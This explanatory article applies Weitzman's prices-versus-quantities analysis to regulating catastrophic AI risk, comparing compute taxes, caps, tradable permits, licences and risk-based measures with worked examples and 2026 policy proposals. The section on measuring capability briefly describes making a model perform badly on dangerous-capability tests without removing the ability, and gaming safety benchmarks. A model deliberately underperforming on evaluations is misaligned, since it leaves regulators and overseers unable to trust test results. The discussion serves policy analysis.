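# Taxes or Caps: Prices versus Quantities for Regulating Catastrophic AI Risk

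## Externalities and the instruments that regulate them

Prices versus quantities is the question of whether a government should reduce a harmful activity by charging for it or by limiting it. A charge lets people decide how much to do at that price, while a limit caps the amount and lets the cost of staying within it vary. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gave the question its modern form, and economists have since applied his analysis mostly to pollution. The question also applies to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that develop the most capable systems may be creating a risk of catastrophe for people who have no part in their decisions. A government that wants to reduce that risk could tax or cap the activity behind it, or require safeguards.

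Governments have almost no experience taxing or capping AI to limit catastrophic risk, so the evidence comes from economic theory, models that run on assumed numbers, and other fields, above all pollution control.

### A risk that falls on other people

Suppose a company is deciding how large to make its next training run, the process in which an AI model learns from data. The main input is compute, the computation used to train or run AI systems. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. A larger run will usually produce a more capable model, which the company can sell access to and which may put it ahead of its rivals. But a more capable model may also be harder to control, or more useful to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, so the larger run may slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. The company keeps the revenue, but a catastrophe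 would harm everyone.

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on other people and that the decision-maker neither pays nor takes into account. Arthur Pigou analysed the problem in 1920, using factory smoke as one of his examples. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, along with higher electricity bills near data centres and lost jobs. They add that any figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe, or for the expected harm, is speculative. This is a serious problem for anyone setting a tax rate.

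An AI developer cannot escape a global catastrophe the way a factory owner can avoid smoke by living upwind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build AI with general human-level abilities and assumes that the danger falls on all the players alike, whereas in a textbook externality a third party bears all of it. One might hope that developers' fear for themselves would be enough to slow them down.

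Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a reason to doubt it. Gan models three AI labs that divide their compute between customers and research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stood to gain. Each lab collects the full benefit of its own speed, including better odds of winning the market, but counts only a third of the hazard that the three would count if they decided together. (Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet.) In the model, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months.

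These numbers describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months from another group's worked example, fits the model to it, and calculates the 69 months from the fitted model. The common rule also leaves out losses to everyone outside the labs and benefits to the labs' customers, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

The externality explains only part of the haste. Labs also hurry because much of what a lab gains by arriving early is a prize that a rival then loses. To separate the externality from this contest, Gan removes them one at a time and averages the results over the order of removal. By this measure, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the catastrophe probability that racing adds when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent. A charge that covered only the hazard would not remove the incentive to beat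 rivals to the prize.

### Where the best amount lies

Economists judge how much of a risky activity is too much by comparing its marginal private benefit with its marginal damage. Marginal private benefit is what one more unit of the activity is worth to the firm, and so what the firm loses by giving that unit up. Marginal damage is the expected harm to others from the same unit. For a catastrophe, expected harm is the added probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If one more unit of training compute raises the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and people value the loss at $40 trillion, the marginal damage is $40 million.

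The table continues with invented numbers for a single firm. The firm does its most valuable training first, so each further unit is worth less to it. Each further unit also does more expected harm than the one before.

| Units of compute in use | Marginal private benefit ($ million) | Marginal damage ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 30 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 |

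Without regulation, the firm uses ten units of compute, the point at which more is worth nothing to it. At four units, a little more compute would bring the firm twice what it would cost other people, so stopping there forgoes a net gain. At eight units, the last bit of compute does more than twice as much harm as good. The best amount is six units, where the two columns are equal. Going from six to ten units costs society a net $120 million, the amount by which the added harm exceeds the firm's added gain.

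Let B(q) be the firm's total benefit from q units and D(q) the expected harm to others. The best amount q\* maximizes B(q) − D(q), which requires B′(q\*) = D′(q\*). In the example, B′(q) = 100 − 10q and D′(q) = 10 + 5q, so q\* = 6.

All this assumes that someone can put a finite value on the loss. If the loss is infinite, any added chance of it outweighs any gain, and the best amount of the activity is zero.

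### The instruments

Price instruments, such as taxes and liability, set what a firm pays per unit of risky activity or harm and let the firm choose the amount. Quantity instruments, such as caps and tradable permits, limit the amount of activity and let its cost vary. Licences and performance standards fit less neatly into either group because they set conditions on a project or system and need not limit total activity.

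| Instrument | What the regulator fixes | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | The payment per unit of activity | The amount of activity, and with it the risk |
| Liability | The rule for who pays after harm occurs | The firm's activity, its precautions and the eventual bill |
| Cap | The maximum amount of activity | The cost of staying under the maximum |
| Tradable permits | The total amount of activity | The permit price, and which firms use the permits |
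| Licence | The conditions for permission to go ahead | The cost of qualifying, and the number of projects that qualify |
| Performance standard | The required safety per system or per unit of activity | The number of systems, and with it the total risk |

**Tax.** A Pigouvian tax equals marginal damage. In the example, it is $40 million per unit at the best amount, and a firm that pays it weighs the harm to others as if the harm were its own. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives a formula for AI in which the tax is a system's revenue multiplied by a misalignment score from 0 to 1, which measures how far the system works against what people want. The tax would take all the revenue from a fully misaligned system. The formula is easy to compute once someone has the score, but it differs greatly from Pigou's rule because the tax on a very dangerous system with no sales would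 be zero.

**Liability.** Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens. It works as a price because a firm that expects to pay will weigh the expected bill against the expected gain. Compulsory insurance turns that future bill into a premium the firm pays in advance. But *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a legal analysis of frontier AI regulation, warns that a catastrophe could cost more than developers are able to pay. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said that no one would hold the developer liable after a loss of control or human extinction.

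**Cap and tradable permits.** A cap can apply to each firm or to the whole industry. Under an industry-wide cap, someone has to decide who may use the allowance. The economist John Dales proposed letting firms decide by trading permits, as Hsu recounts in *Prices versus quantities*, an encyclopedia chapter on environmental law. If one lab holds a permit for a unit of compute that it values at $20 million, and another lab values the same unit at $70 million, both gain from a sale at any price in between, and total compute stays the same. The regulator gives up control of the permit price, which can change sharply. Hsu notes that permits in the US sulphur dioxide trading programme fell from a high of $326 to $65 in less than two years.

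Trading permits works best when each unit does the same harm no matter who uses it, which may not be true for AI. A commenter on *Data Taxation*, an Effective Altruism Forum proposal to tax training data, argued that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds more risk than those that follow. If so, risk rises when a trailing lab sells a permit to the leader, even though total compute stays the same. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's paper, reaches the related result that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

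**Licence.** A licence is a permission that an authority can refuse. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a licensing scheme for advanced AI and justifies it partly by the externality that the risks spread over large populations while developers and users receive most of the reward. Licensing does not limit the total amount of activity unless the authority also limits the number of licences.

**Performance standard.** Total harm can grow even when every producer meets a performance standard. The Canadian province of Alberta regulated greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output, and by Hsu's account its oil sands producers met their targets while their total emissions rose, because they produced so much more oil. Similarly, if a rule held every AI model to the same failure rate, total risk could still grow with the number of models in use.

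### When a tax and a cap give the same result

A regulator who knows both columns of the table can reach six units with either a tax or a cap. Under a tax of $40 million per unit, the firm maximises B(q) − 40q, so it stops at six units, where its marginal private benefit has fallen to $40 million. Under a cap of six, the firm uses its whole allowance, because each of those units is worth at least $40 million to it. If the regulator issues six permits and lets several firms trade them, the permits sell for $40 million each, provided the firms' combined benefits match the table.

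Weitzman proved in general that, with complete knowledge and perfect certainty, there is "a formal identity between the use of prices ...". The proof assumes convexity, which here means roughly that each extra unit benefits the firm less and harms others more than the one before. Under these conditions, a tax and a cap can produce the same amount of activity and the same risk, but who gets the money can differ. The tax raises $240 million for the government, while a cap with a free allowance leaves that sum with the firm.

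Many economists favor taxes, but Weitzman thought their usual reasons were weak. They often say that setting a price requires less information. He replied that a regulator needs exactly the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity. He also observed that large companies almost never use internal prices to run their divisions, although they are free to do so.

Any reason to prefer one instrument over the other must therefore come from elsewhere, most plausibly from uncertainty. Suppose compute is worth $30 million more per unit than the regulator believed, so that the best amount is now eight units. The firm would use nine units under the $40 million tax but only six under the cap. Which error causes the larger loss depends on how steeply marginal benefit and marginal damage change, which is the core of Weitzman's relative-slopes rule.

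Uncertainty about how much protection safety research provides has a similar effect. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares rules for a lab under this uncertainty. Fixing how the lab divides its compute also fixes when new capabilities arrive but lets the risk vary, whereas limiting monthly hazard fixes the risk and lets the delay vary.

Ease of enforcement can also decide between otherwise equal instruments. Weitzman's example was an open-pit mine, where inspectors can hardly measure the pollutant that seeps into the ground but can easily check whether the mine has installed a given technology. This puts a tax per unit of pollution at a disadvantage. AI has the same difficulty, since auditors may be able to check how much compute a lab uses, but a rule about hazard requires someone to assess the hazard itself.

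Politics is another reason to prefer one instrument over the other. Weitzman imagined a government agency setting prices while the legislature sets quantities. The agency could adjust more quickly, but he thought it might be more likely to give in to special interests.

### Proposals in 2026

Whether to use these instruments to regulate AI was a fairly academic question until recently. As of late 2026, taxes on compute, caps on compute and limits on the pace of development all have advocates.

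Concern about catastrophe seldom seems to be the motive for proposing AI taxes. According to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes new AI taxes, the politician Andrew Yang wants a compute tax, and the economist Simon Johnson has called one a sensible option for slowing automation. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that government should help workers adapt instead. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, find that many supporters of an AI tax mainly want money for displaced workers.

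On the quantity side, the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* provides draft text for a worldwide limit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also proposes permits, but to make AI more efficient and cut its energy use.

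The debate about pace concerns catastrophe most directly. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed with a set of possible rules. OpenAI says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about pace should go through democratic processes and not rest with any one lab. So far the US government has settled for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

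## Weitzman's result on prices and quantities

When a regulator misjudges what compute is worth to firms, a tax and a cap err in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the firm used one unit too many under the tax and two too few under the cap. The extra unit did $7.5 million more harm than good, while the two units ruled out by the cap would have produced a net benefit of $30 million. The tax was therefore better in that case, but the cap would have been better if marginal damage had risen steeply enough. Weitzman derived the conditions under which each instrument is better.

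### Deriving the rule

Suppose a firm's marginal private benefit from its q-th unit of compute is a + θ − cq, and marginal damage is m + dq. The slopes c and d measure how fast marginal benefit falls and marginal damage rises. The shock θ, which has mean zero and variance σ², is the difference between the firm's marginal benefit and what the regulator expects it to be. The firm knows θ when it decides how much compute to use, but the regulator has to choose a tax or a cap without knowing it.

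**The cap.** The regulator sets the cap q̂ where expected marginal private benefit equals marginal damage. Since θ is zero on average, this means a − cq̂ = m + dq̂, so

q̂ = (a − m)/(c + d).

A firm that pays a tax of t per unit of compute adds compute until a + θ − cq = t. Changing the tax rate changes the average amount of compute but not the variation around it. The best rate is therefore the one that makes the average q̂, which is t = a − cq̂. The firm then uses q̂ + θ/c.

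**The best amount.** Someone who knew θ would choose the amount at which a + θ − cq = m + dq. That amount is q̂ + θ/(c + d).

The cap misses the best amount by θ/(c + d). The tax misses it in the other direction by θ/c − θ/(c + d) = θd/[c(c + d)], which is d/c times as large as the error under the cap.

**The losses.** Missing the best amount by e units costs (c + d)e²/2, the area of the triangle between the two marginal curves. The loss is θ²/[2(c + d)] under the cap and θ²d²/[2c²(c + d)] under the tax. Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over θ gives the expected advantage of the tax:

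Δ = σ²(c − d)/(2c²).

This is the relative-slopes rule, under which the tax does better when c exceeds d and the cap does better when d exceeds c. If marginal damage is nearly flat, every unit of compute does about the same harm, so a tax equal to that harm stays about right whatever compute turns out to be worth. If marginal damage is very steep, the best amount of compute hardly changes with its value, so a cap at that amount stays about right.

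Readers who turn to the 1974 paper will find the labels reversed. Weitzman treats the regulated good as something desirable, such as clean air. His benefit B is the damage that people avoid, and his cost C is what the firm gives up. He writes the result as

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

Here C″ is the slope c and B″ is −d, and substituting them gives the formula above.

### Two worked cases

Let a = 24, m = 0 and c = 2, with all values in millions of dollars. The shock θ is +2 or −2 with equal odds, so σ² = 4.

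If marginal damage is steep, with d = 10, the best cap is 24/12 = 2 units and the best tax is 24 − 2 × 2 = 20. The formula gives Δ = 4 × (2 − 10)/8 = −4, so the tax does $4 million worse than the cap. If marginal damage is shallow, with d = 0.5, the best cap is 9.6 units and the best tax is 4.8. Then Δ = 4 × (2 − 0.5)/8 = 0.75, so the tax does $750,000 better.

Computing the loss in each state confirms both results:

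| Slope of damage (d) | Shock (θ) | Best amount | Amount under cap | Amount under tax | Loss under cap ($ million) | Loss under tax ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2 | 2.17 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 | 4.17 |
| 10 | −2 | 1.83 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 4.17 |
| 0.5 | +2 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the firm uses a third unit under the tax that it could not use under the cap. That unit is worth $21 million to the firm but does $25 million of harm, which accounts for the difference of $4 million. In the third row, the firm also uses one more unit under the tax than under the cap, but that unit is worth $5.8 million and does only $5.05 million of harm.

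### The height of damage and the slope of damage

The formula for Δ does not contain m, the part of marginal damage that is the same for every unit. If each unit in the shallow case did $10 million more harm, the best cap would fall from 9.6 units to 5.6, and the best tax would rise from $4.8 million to $12.8 million. The tax would still do better than the cap by $750,000.

The height of damage therefore determines how strict the policy should be, and the slope determines whether a tax or a cap is better. Showing that advanced AI could kill a great many people gives a strong reason for a strict policy, but that policy could be a very high tax. To argue for a cap on these grounds, one also has to show that each further unit of activity is much more dangerous than the one before.

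Uncertainty about damage alone does not favor either instrument. Suppose marginal damage is higher than expected by η, which has a mean of zero and is unrelated to θ. The firm has no reason to respond to η under either a tax or a cap. Under the cap, the expected extra damage is E[η] × q̂, which is zero. Under the tax, it is E[η(q̂ + θ/c)], which is also zero because η and θ are unrelated. The policy may be far too lax or far too strict, but the expected loss is the same for both instruments. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, confirmed that this still holds when the regulator must set policy for two periods at once.

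So even enormous disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe is not a reason to prefer a tax or a cap. The exception is when compute tends to be most valuable in the same circumstances in which it is most dangerous, which favors a cap.

Uncertainty about the firm's benefit, by contrast, affects the size of Δ but never its sign. If the shock in the example were ±4, σ² would be four times as large, and the tax would do $16 million worse than the cap in the steep case and $3 million better in the shallow one. With no uncertainty about θ, Δ is zero.

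### When too much would be disastrous

Weitzman noticed that the formula is lopsided. With c = 2 and σ² = 4, the tax does better than the cap by at most $1 million, however flat marginal damage is. But at d = 22 it does worse by $10 million, and the shortfall grows as marginal damage steepens, as long as the formula applies. The tax can have a very large advantage only when both slopes are close to zero and marginal damage is the flatter of the two. He concluded that planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer quantities, because quantities are better for avoiding "very bad planning mistakes".

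Since Weitzman writes about desirable goods, the disasters in his examples come from having too little of something. In one, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines and the military to supply the planes would be wasteful, because some could do it more cheaply than others. Offering a price for flights would avoid that waste but might bring too few planes. He also mentions the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. He writes that "it doesn't pay to 'fool around' with prices" in emergencies and natural calamities. The same reasoning applies to having too much of a dangerous activity, because that amounts to having too little safety.

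A tax can also go badly wrong when c is small, even if damage is not especially steep. A firm whose marginal private benefit is nearly flat will respond strongly to a small change in price. With c = 2, setting the tax $1 million too low adds half a unit of compute, but with c = 0.1 it adds ten units. An AI lab might respond this way if it expected each further unit of training compute to be almost as valuable as the last. If a lab could not obtain more chips this year at any price, its use of compute would barely respond to the tax, so a tax and a cap would lead to almost the same amount.

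The regulator may not know how strongly firms respond to a tax. Weitzman shows in a footnote that this uncertainty favors quantities. In the notation used here, his result becomes

Δ = σ²[c − (1 + δ²)d]/(2c²),

where δ is the standard deviation of the firm's response divided by its average. If the standard deviation is half the average, the slope of damage counts for 25 percent more than it otherwise would. For a compute tax, with almost no past experience to learn from, the uncertainty could easily be larger.

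### More than one firm

The derivation assumes a single firm, but it also applies to an industry whose firms can trade permits. Trading equalizes marginal private benefit across firms, so the industry responds like one firm.

A tax has an additional advantage when firms cannot trade their quotas. Under a tax, firms that value compute highly use more of it and the others use less, which fixed quotas prevent. If n similar firms face independent shocks, Weitzman's formula implies that quotas do better only when d is more than n times c, where c is now the slope for the whole industry. With five labs, marginal damage would have to be more than five times as steep as the industry's marginal private benefit.

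This advantage disappears if the same shock hits every firm. Weitzman expected shocks to be closely correlated among producers that use similar technology, as the leading AI labs probably do. A discovery that makes training compute more valuable to one lab will often do the same for the others.

### What the derivation assumes

Weitzman thought the ideal policy would be a schedule specifying what the firm should do in every circumstance, but he considered this too complicated to write and too hard to follow. He instead compared a single price with a single quantity, such as a tax rate with a cap, because both are simple and governments already use them.

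Weitzman also assumed that the regulator cannot change its choice for some time. If regulators could revise their instruments continually and firms responded at once, the choice between prices and quantities would no longer matter. In his 2018 paper, he had in mind a regulatory cycle of perhaps five to ten years, which is a long time in AI.

The table lists the main assumptions, with the later sections that relax them.

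| Assumption | Why it may fail for AI | Later section |
|---|---|---|
| Both marginal curves are straight lines | Danger may jump when a model gains a particular capability | How steeply damage rises near dangerous capabilities |
| Shocks are small, leave the slopes unchanged and have no connection with damage | A breakthrough may make compute both more valuable and more dangerous | When private gains and dangers rise together |
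| Harm depends only on current activity | Trained models and published methods remain after training ends | What accumulates: stock and flow externalities |
| The regulator chooses one tax rate or one cap | A regulator could sell extra permits at a set price, or raise the tax rate as activity grows | Combining taxes and caps |
| The regulator does not revise its choice | Firms' behaviour may reveal information that the regulator can use | Regulating when firms learn more than the regulator |
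| Firms comply fully, and the regulator can measure the activity | Labs may hide compute or move it abroad, and compute is an imperfect measure of danger | What to tax or cap: compute, capability or estimated risk; Common levies and global caps between countries |

### The rule applied to carbon

Economists have applied the rule most thoroughly to greenhouse gases, and they have mostly favored taxes. Because the gases accumulate, one year's emissions are a small part of the total in the atmosphere. The last ton emitted in a year therefore does about as much harm as the first, so the marginal damage curve is very flat.

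In *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, the economist William Pizer (1997) estimated the difference using a model of the world economy and climate. The model had 13 uncertain quantities, including economic growth, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. He drew thousands of possible combinations of their values and searched for the tax and the cap with the highest expected net benefit. The best tax produced an expected gain of $337 billion over doing nothing, and the best cap produced $69 billion.

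The tax began at about $7 per ton of carbon in 2010 and rose over time. The cap began at 13 billion tons, compared with emissions of about 8.5 billion tons in 1990. The best cap was this loose because a tighter one would have been extremely expensive if the economy grew quickly. In more than three quarters of the combinations, emissions would have stayed below the cap anyway.

The model also shows how costly a badly chosen cap can be. Holding emissions at their 1990 level, a target under discussion at the time, produced an expected loss of more than $3 trillion. This qualifies Weitzman's remark about planning mistakes, because his formula compares the best tax with the best cap, and a regulator may not choose either one.

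Pizer also tested Weitzman's formula on the year 2010 alone. In his model, c was 5.4, d was 0.0012 and σ² was 270, so the formula gave the tax an advantage of about $25 billion, or $10 billion when discounted to 1995. But the full simulation of the same year gave a gain of about $2.5 billion for the tax and $0.3 billion for the cap. The tax did better under both methods, but the formula overstated the difference more than fourfold. Several of the formula's assumptions did not hold: the cost curves were not straight, the shocks changed their slopes, and in about half the cases the cap did not restrict emissions.

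The conclusion about carbon does not automatically carry over to AI. Marginal private benefit in Pizer's model was 4,500 times as steep as marginal damage, so the tax would still have been the better choice even if the estimates had contained very large errors. There seem to be no comparable estimates of either slope for AI compute.

Pizer's model also assumed that damages rose smoothly with temperature, and critics objected that this left out catastrophe. In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) therefore repeated the comparison with damages that became very steep above three degrees of warming. The tax still did better until damages rose with the sixth power of temperature, which meant that six degrees of warming would destroy nearly half of world output. With even steeper damages, the cap did better, but never by more than 10 percent. Both policies produced very large gains because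 both avoided most of the catastrophe.

The cap's advantage was small partly because it limited emissions, while the catastrophe depended on temperature. The warming from a given amount of emissions was uncertain, so even the cap had to be stricter than most cases required to prevent disaster in the worst ones. A cap on compute would have the same weakness if compute were only loosely related to the danger a model poses.

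## What to tax or cap: compute, capability or estimated risk

To tax or cap an activity, a regulator must first choose what to measure. Pizer's cap applied to emissions, although the danger came from temperature. This problem is harder for AI because nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe. A regulator could measure the compute developers use, the capabilities their models show in tests, or the risk an expert believes their models pose.

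According to Faivre and Cen, a good tax base is something that officials can verify from records, that is closely related to the harm, and that the taxpayer can reduce. The quantity limited by a cap needs the same qualities. When the harm is a catastrophe, the regulator also has to know the quantity in advance, because a bill sent afterwards can't prevent the harm.

| What the regulator counts | Can anyone measure it before the harm? | How closely does it track danger? | How could firms lower it without reducing danger? |
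|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, before training starts | Loosely, and the relation changes as methods improve | Split up runs, use better algorithms, or spend less on training and more on running the model |
| Capability | Mostly after training | More closely, if the tests are good | Make the model do badly in the tests |
| Estimated risk | Yes, but only as a judgment | As closely as the judgment is right | Choose lenient assessors or show them favorable evidence |

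### Why compute is easy to count

A developer planning a training run can estimate its total compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the time they will run. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) roughly estimates that a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 116 days, so a regulator could know the size of the run months before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this among the advantages of compute, along with the possibility that data-centre operators could check a developer's figures.

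Regulators would also have few companies to monitor. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Cloud providers already track their customers' use by the chip-hour. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Aguirre describes chips that would stop working unless a regulator kept renewing permission for a set amount of computation.

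The count still needs rules about what to include. A developer can train a small model on the output of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model will appear to have used little compute unless the larger model's compute counts too, as it would under Aguirre's rules. His rules leave out discarded trial models, however, so a firm could use far more compute than the limit while developing a model that complies. The World Economic Forum proposal for tradable permits acknowledges that developers may also split up their work to stay below a threshold.

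### How a fixed limit loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, a limit of C FLOP permits performance that would originally have taken C × gᵗ FLOP, a quantity known as effective compute. If efficiency triples each year, a fixed cap permits nine times the effective compute after two years, so the cap would have to fall to a ninth of its original level to stay as strict.

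The actual rate is uncertain. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. He warns that if the most capable systems improve as quickly, a compute limit will not be useful for very long. Image recognition is a poor guide to today's general-purpose models, so the table covers a range of assumed rates, none of which is a forecast.

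| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | After three years | Cap after two years that is as strict as 10²⁷ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 16 times | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 times | 16 times | 64 times | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |

A regulator might write a schedule of cuts to the cap into law, assuming that efficiency doubles each year. If efficiency quadrupled each year instead, the cap would allow eight times the intended effective compute after three years. The regulator would therefore have to keep measuring progress and revising the cap.

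A tax per FLOP also weakens as efficiency improves. In the earlier example, the regulator wanted the firm to use six units and could achieve this with a tax of $40 million per unit or a cap of six. Suppose the firm's benefit and the harm to others both depend on effective compute, and efficiency triples each year for two years. The tax then falls to about $4.4 million per effective unit, and the firm uses about 9.6 effective units. The cap allows 54 effective units, but the firm has no use for more than ten, so the cap no longer restricts it. Restoring the original result would require multiplying the tax by nine or dividing the cap by nine. In practice, the firm's demand for effective compute would probably also grow, and either a tax or a cap could speed up efficiency gains by rewarding them.

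### Compute after training, and dangers that compute misses

A rule about training alone leaves out inference, the computation that runs a finished model. Some models solve harder problems when they compute for longer before answering, and a firm with more chips can run more copies at once. *The California Report* describes a growing shift of compute from training to inference. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), a system's capabilities and risks depend increasingly on the computing power that runs it and on the software and other models that developers connect to it. A lab could therefore comply with a cap on training and still build a more dangerous system by running the same model with more computing power or connecting it to other software and models.

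Aguirre proposes a second limit, on how fast a system may run. Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference, because they fear that a cap on all AI compute would be harsh and damage research. This fits their aim of saving energy, but it would do little about a catastrophe that begins with training a more dangerous model.

Compute is also a poor guide to what a model is for or who can use it. Aguirre suggests stricter treatment for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and cannot act by itself. Such a system might need much less compute than a general chatbot. *The California Report* points out that training compute does not reflect how widely people adopt a model, and concludes that regulators who use compute thresholds at all should use them as a first filter.

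Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains. The presumption gives the developer extra duties but does not cap compute, so a developer that meets them can make its next run ten times as large. In the United States, a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

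A rough measure of risk does less damage when it triggers reporting than when it sets a cap. A developer whose harmless training run crosses a reporting threshold loses some time to paperwork and tests, whereas a cap would prevent the run altogether. Neither rule catches a dangerous run that stays below the threshold.

### Measuring capability

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks in which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and controls. Such thresholds measure danger more directly than a count of FLOP does. Better algorithms do not loosen them, because a model that can design a pathogen crosses the threshold however little compute went into it.

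The main weakness of capability tests is that they come too late to prevent training, because evaluators can test only a model that already exists. A test may justify holding back a release. Testing at intervals during training would help, but a lab would still have to create the dangerous ability before detecting it.

The tests are also incomplete. Miotti (2025) argues in *Taking control*, a set of proposals written for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, that this approach needs a full list of dangerous scenarios and capabilities, with a reliable test for each, and that neither the list nor the tests exist. People regularly discover new abilities in models that already have millions of users, so failing a safety test is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than passing is that it is safe.

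If a firm must pay more when its model does well at a dangerous task, it also has a reason to make the model do badly on the test without removing the ability. Faivre and Cen see a similar problem with tax exemptions for models that score well on safety benchmarks. They warn that unless someone monitors and updates the benchmarks, firms may meet them without reducing the risk much.

Capability would also be hard to tax because it has no natural unit. To combine scores in virology, hacking and persuasion into one number, a regulator would have to invent the weights. Capability tests are better suited to licences and required safeguards, which depend only on whether a model crosses a threshold, than to a tax or a tradable cap.

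### Measuring risk directly

The most direct approach is to tax or cap the risk itself, as estimated by experts. A risk ceiling, such as Gan's limit on monthly hazard, works this way. If the estimates were accurate, they would track danger better than any other measure.

Published estimates of the risk are very rough. Miotti reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, so even one person's estimate spans a factor of two and a half. Such figures also describe the danger of AI as a whole, whereas setting a tax requires an estimate of the danger that one more unit of activity adds.

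Even modest-sounding disagreements about that added danger would produce very different taxes. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per unit of compute implied a tax of $40 million. An assessor who put the chance at one in 100,000 would set the tax at $400 million, and one who put it at one in ten million would set it at $4 million. Assessors have no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check their estimates.

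Firms that could choose their assessor would look for the lowest risk estimate. A regulator could prevent this by assigning assessors or averaging several estimates, but averaging does not correct a mistake that all the assessors make.

Miotti recommends learning from nuclear safety, where the US regulator has set a limit of 0.1 percent on the increase in cancer risk for people living near a reactor. But nuclear engineers have decades of records of how reactors and their parts fail. Miotti acknowledges that AI experts do not yet know how to show that a powerful system is safe.

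The World Economic Forum article, by Joel Christoph, combines compute with a judgment of risk. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and independent evaluations would set a multiplier on the number of permits each developer needs. Suppose one permit covers 10²⁵ FLOP and costs $10 million. A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 20 permits with a multiplier of 2, but only five with a multiplier of 0.5. If better safeguards lowered its multiplier from 2 to 0.5, the developer would save $150 million.

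These permits would reward safety even if the evaluators only ranked developers correctly. To limit total risk, the evaluators would also have to get the size of each multiplier right. A developer that deserved a multiplier of 2 but received 0.5 would create four times as much risk as its permits represented. Christoph compares the scheme to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, where banks can likewise game the measures regulators use.

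### Proposals aimed at catastrophe

Miotti's cap would prohibit anyone except one international laboratory from training a system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would first have to give a regulator evidence of safety for any system above a lower "danger threshold". The international body in charge would revise both numbers as algorithms improved. The cap would be a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's extra duties, so only the international laboratory could legally train a model large enough to trigger them.

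Aguirre would set the training limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher, and would limit a system's operation to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100 chips. No system had used that much training compute when he wrote in March 2025. The limits differ partly because Miotti wants to prevent private companies from reaching human-level AI, while Aguirre's caps are meant to stop superintelligence. Aguirre relies on liability and licensing for systems below his caps because he thinks only a very low cap would prevent human-level AI. He describes compute as a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk".

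Both proposals limit the size of each system rather than the industry's total compute. A company could train ten systems just under the limit, and total risk could grow with their number. Limiting each system makes sense if almost all the danger comes from the most powerful one, but it differs from the cap in Weitzman's analysis. Christoph's permits are closer to that cap because they limit a total.

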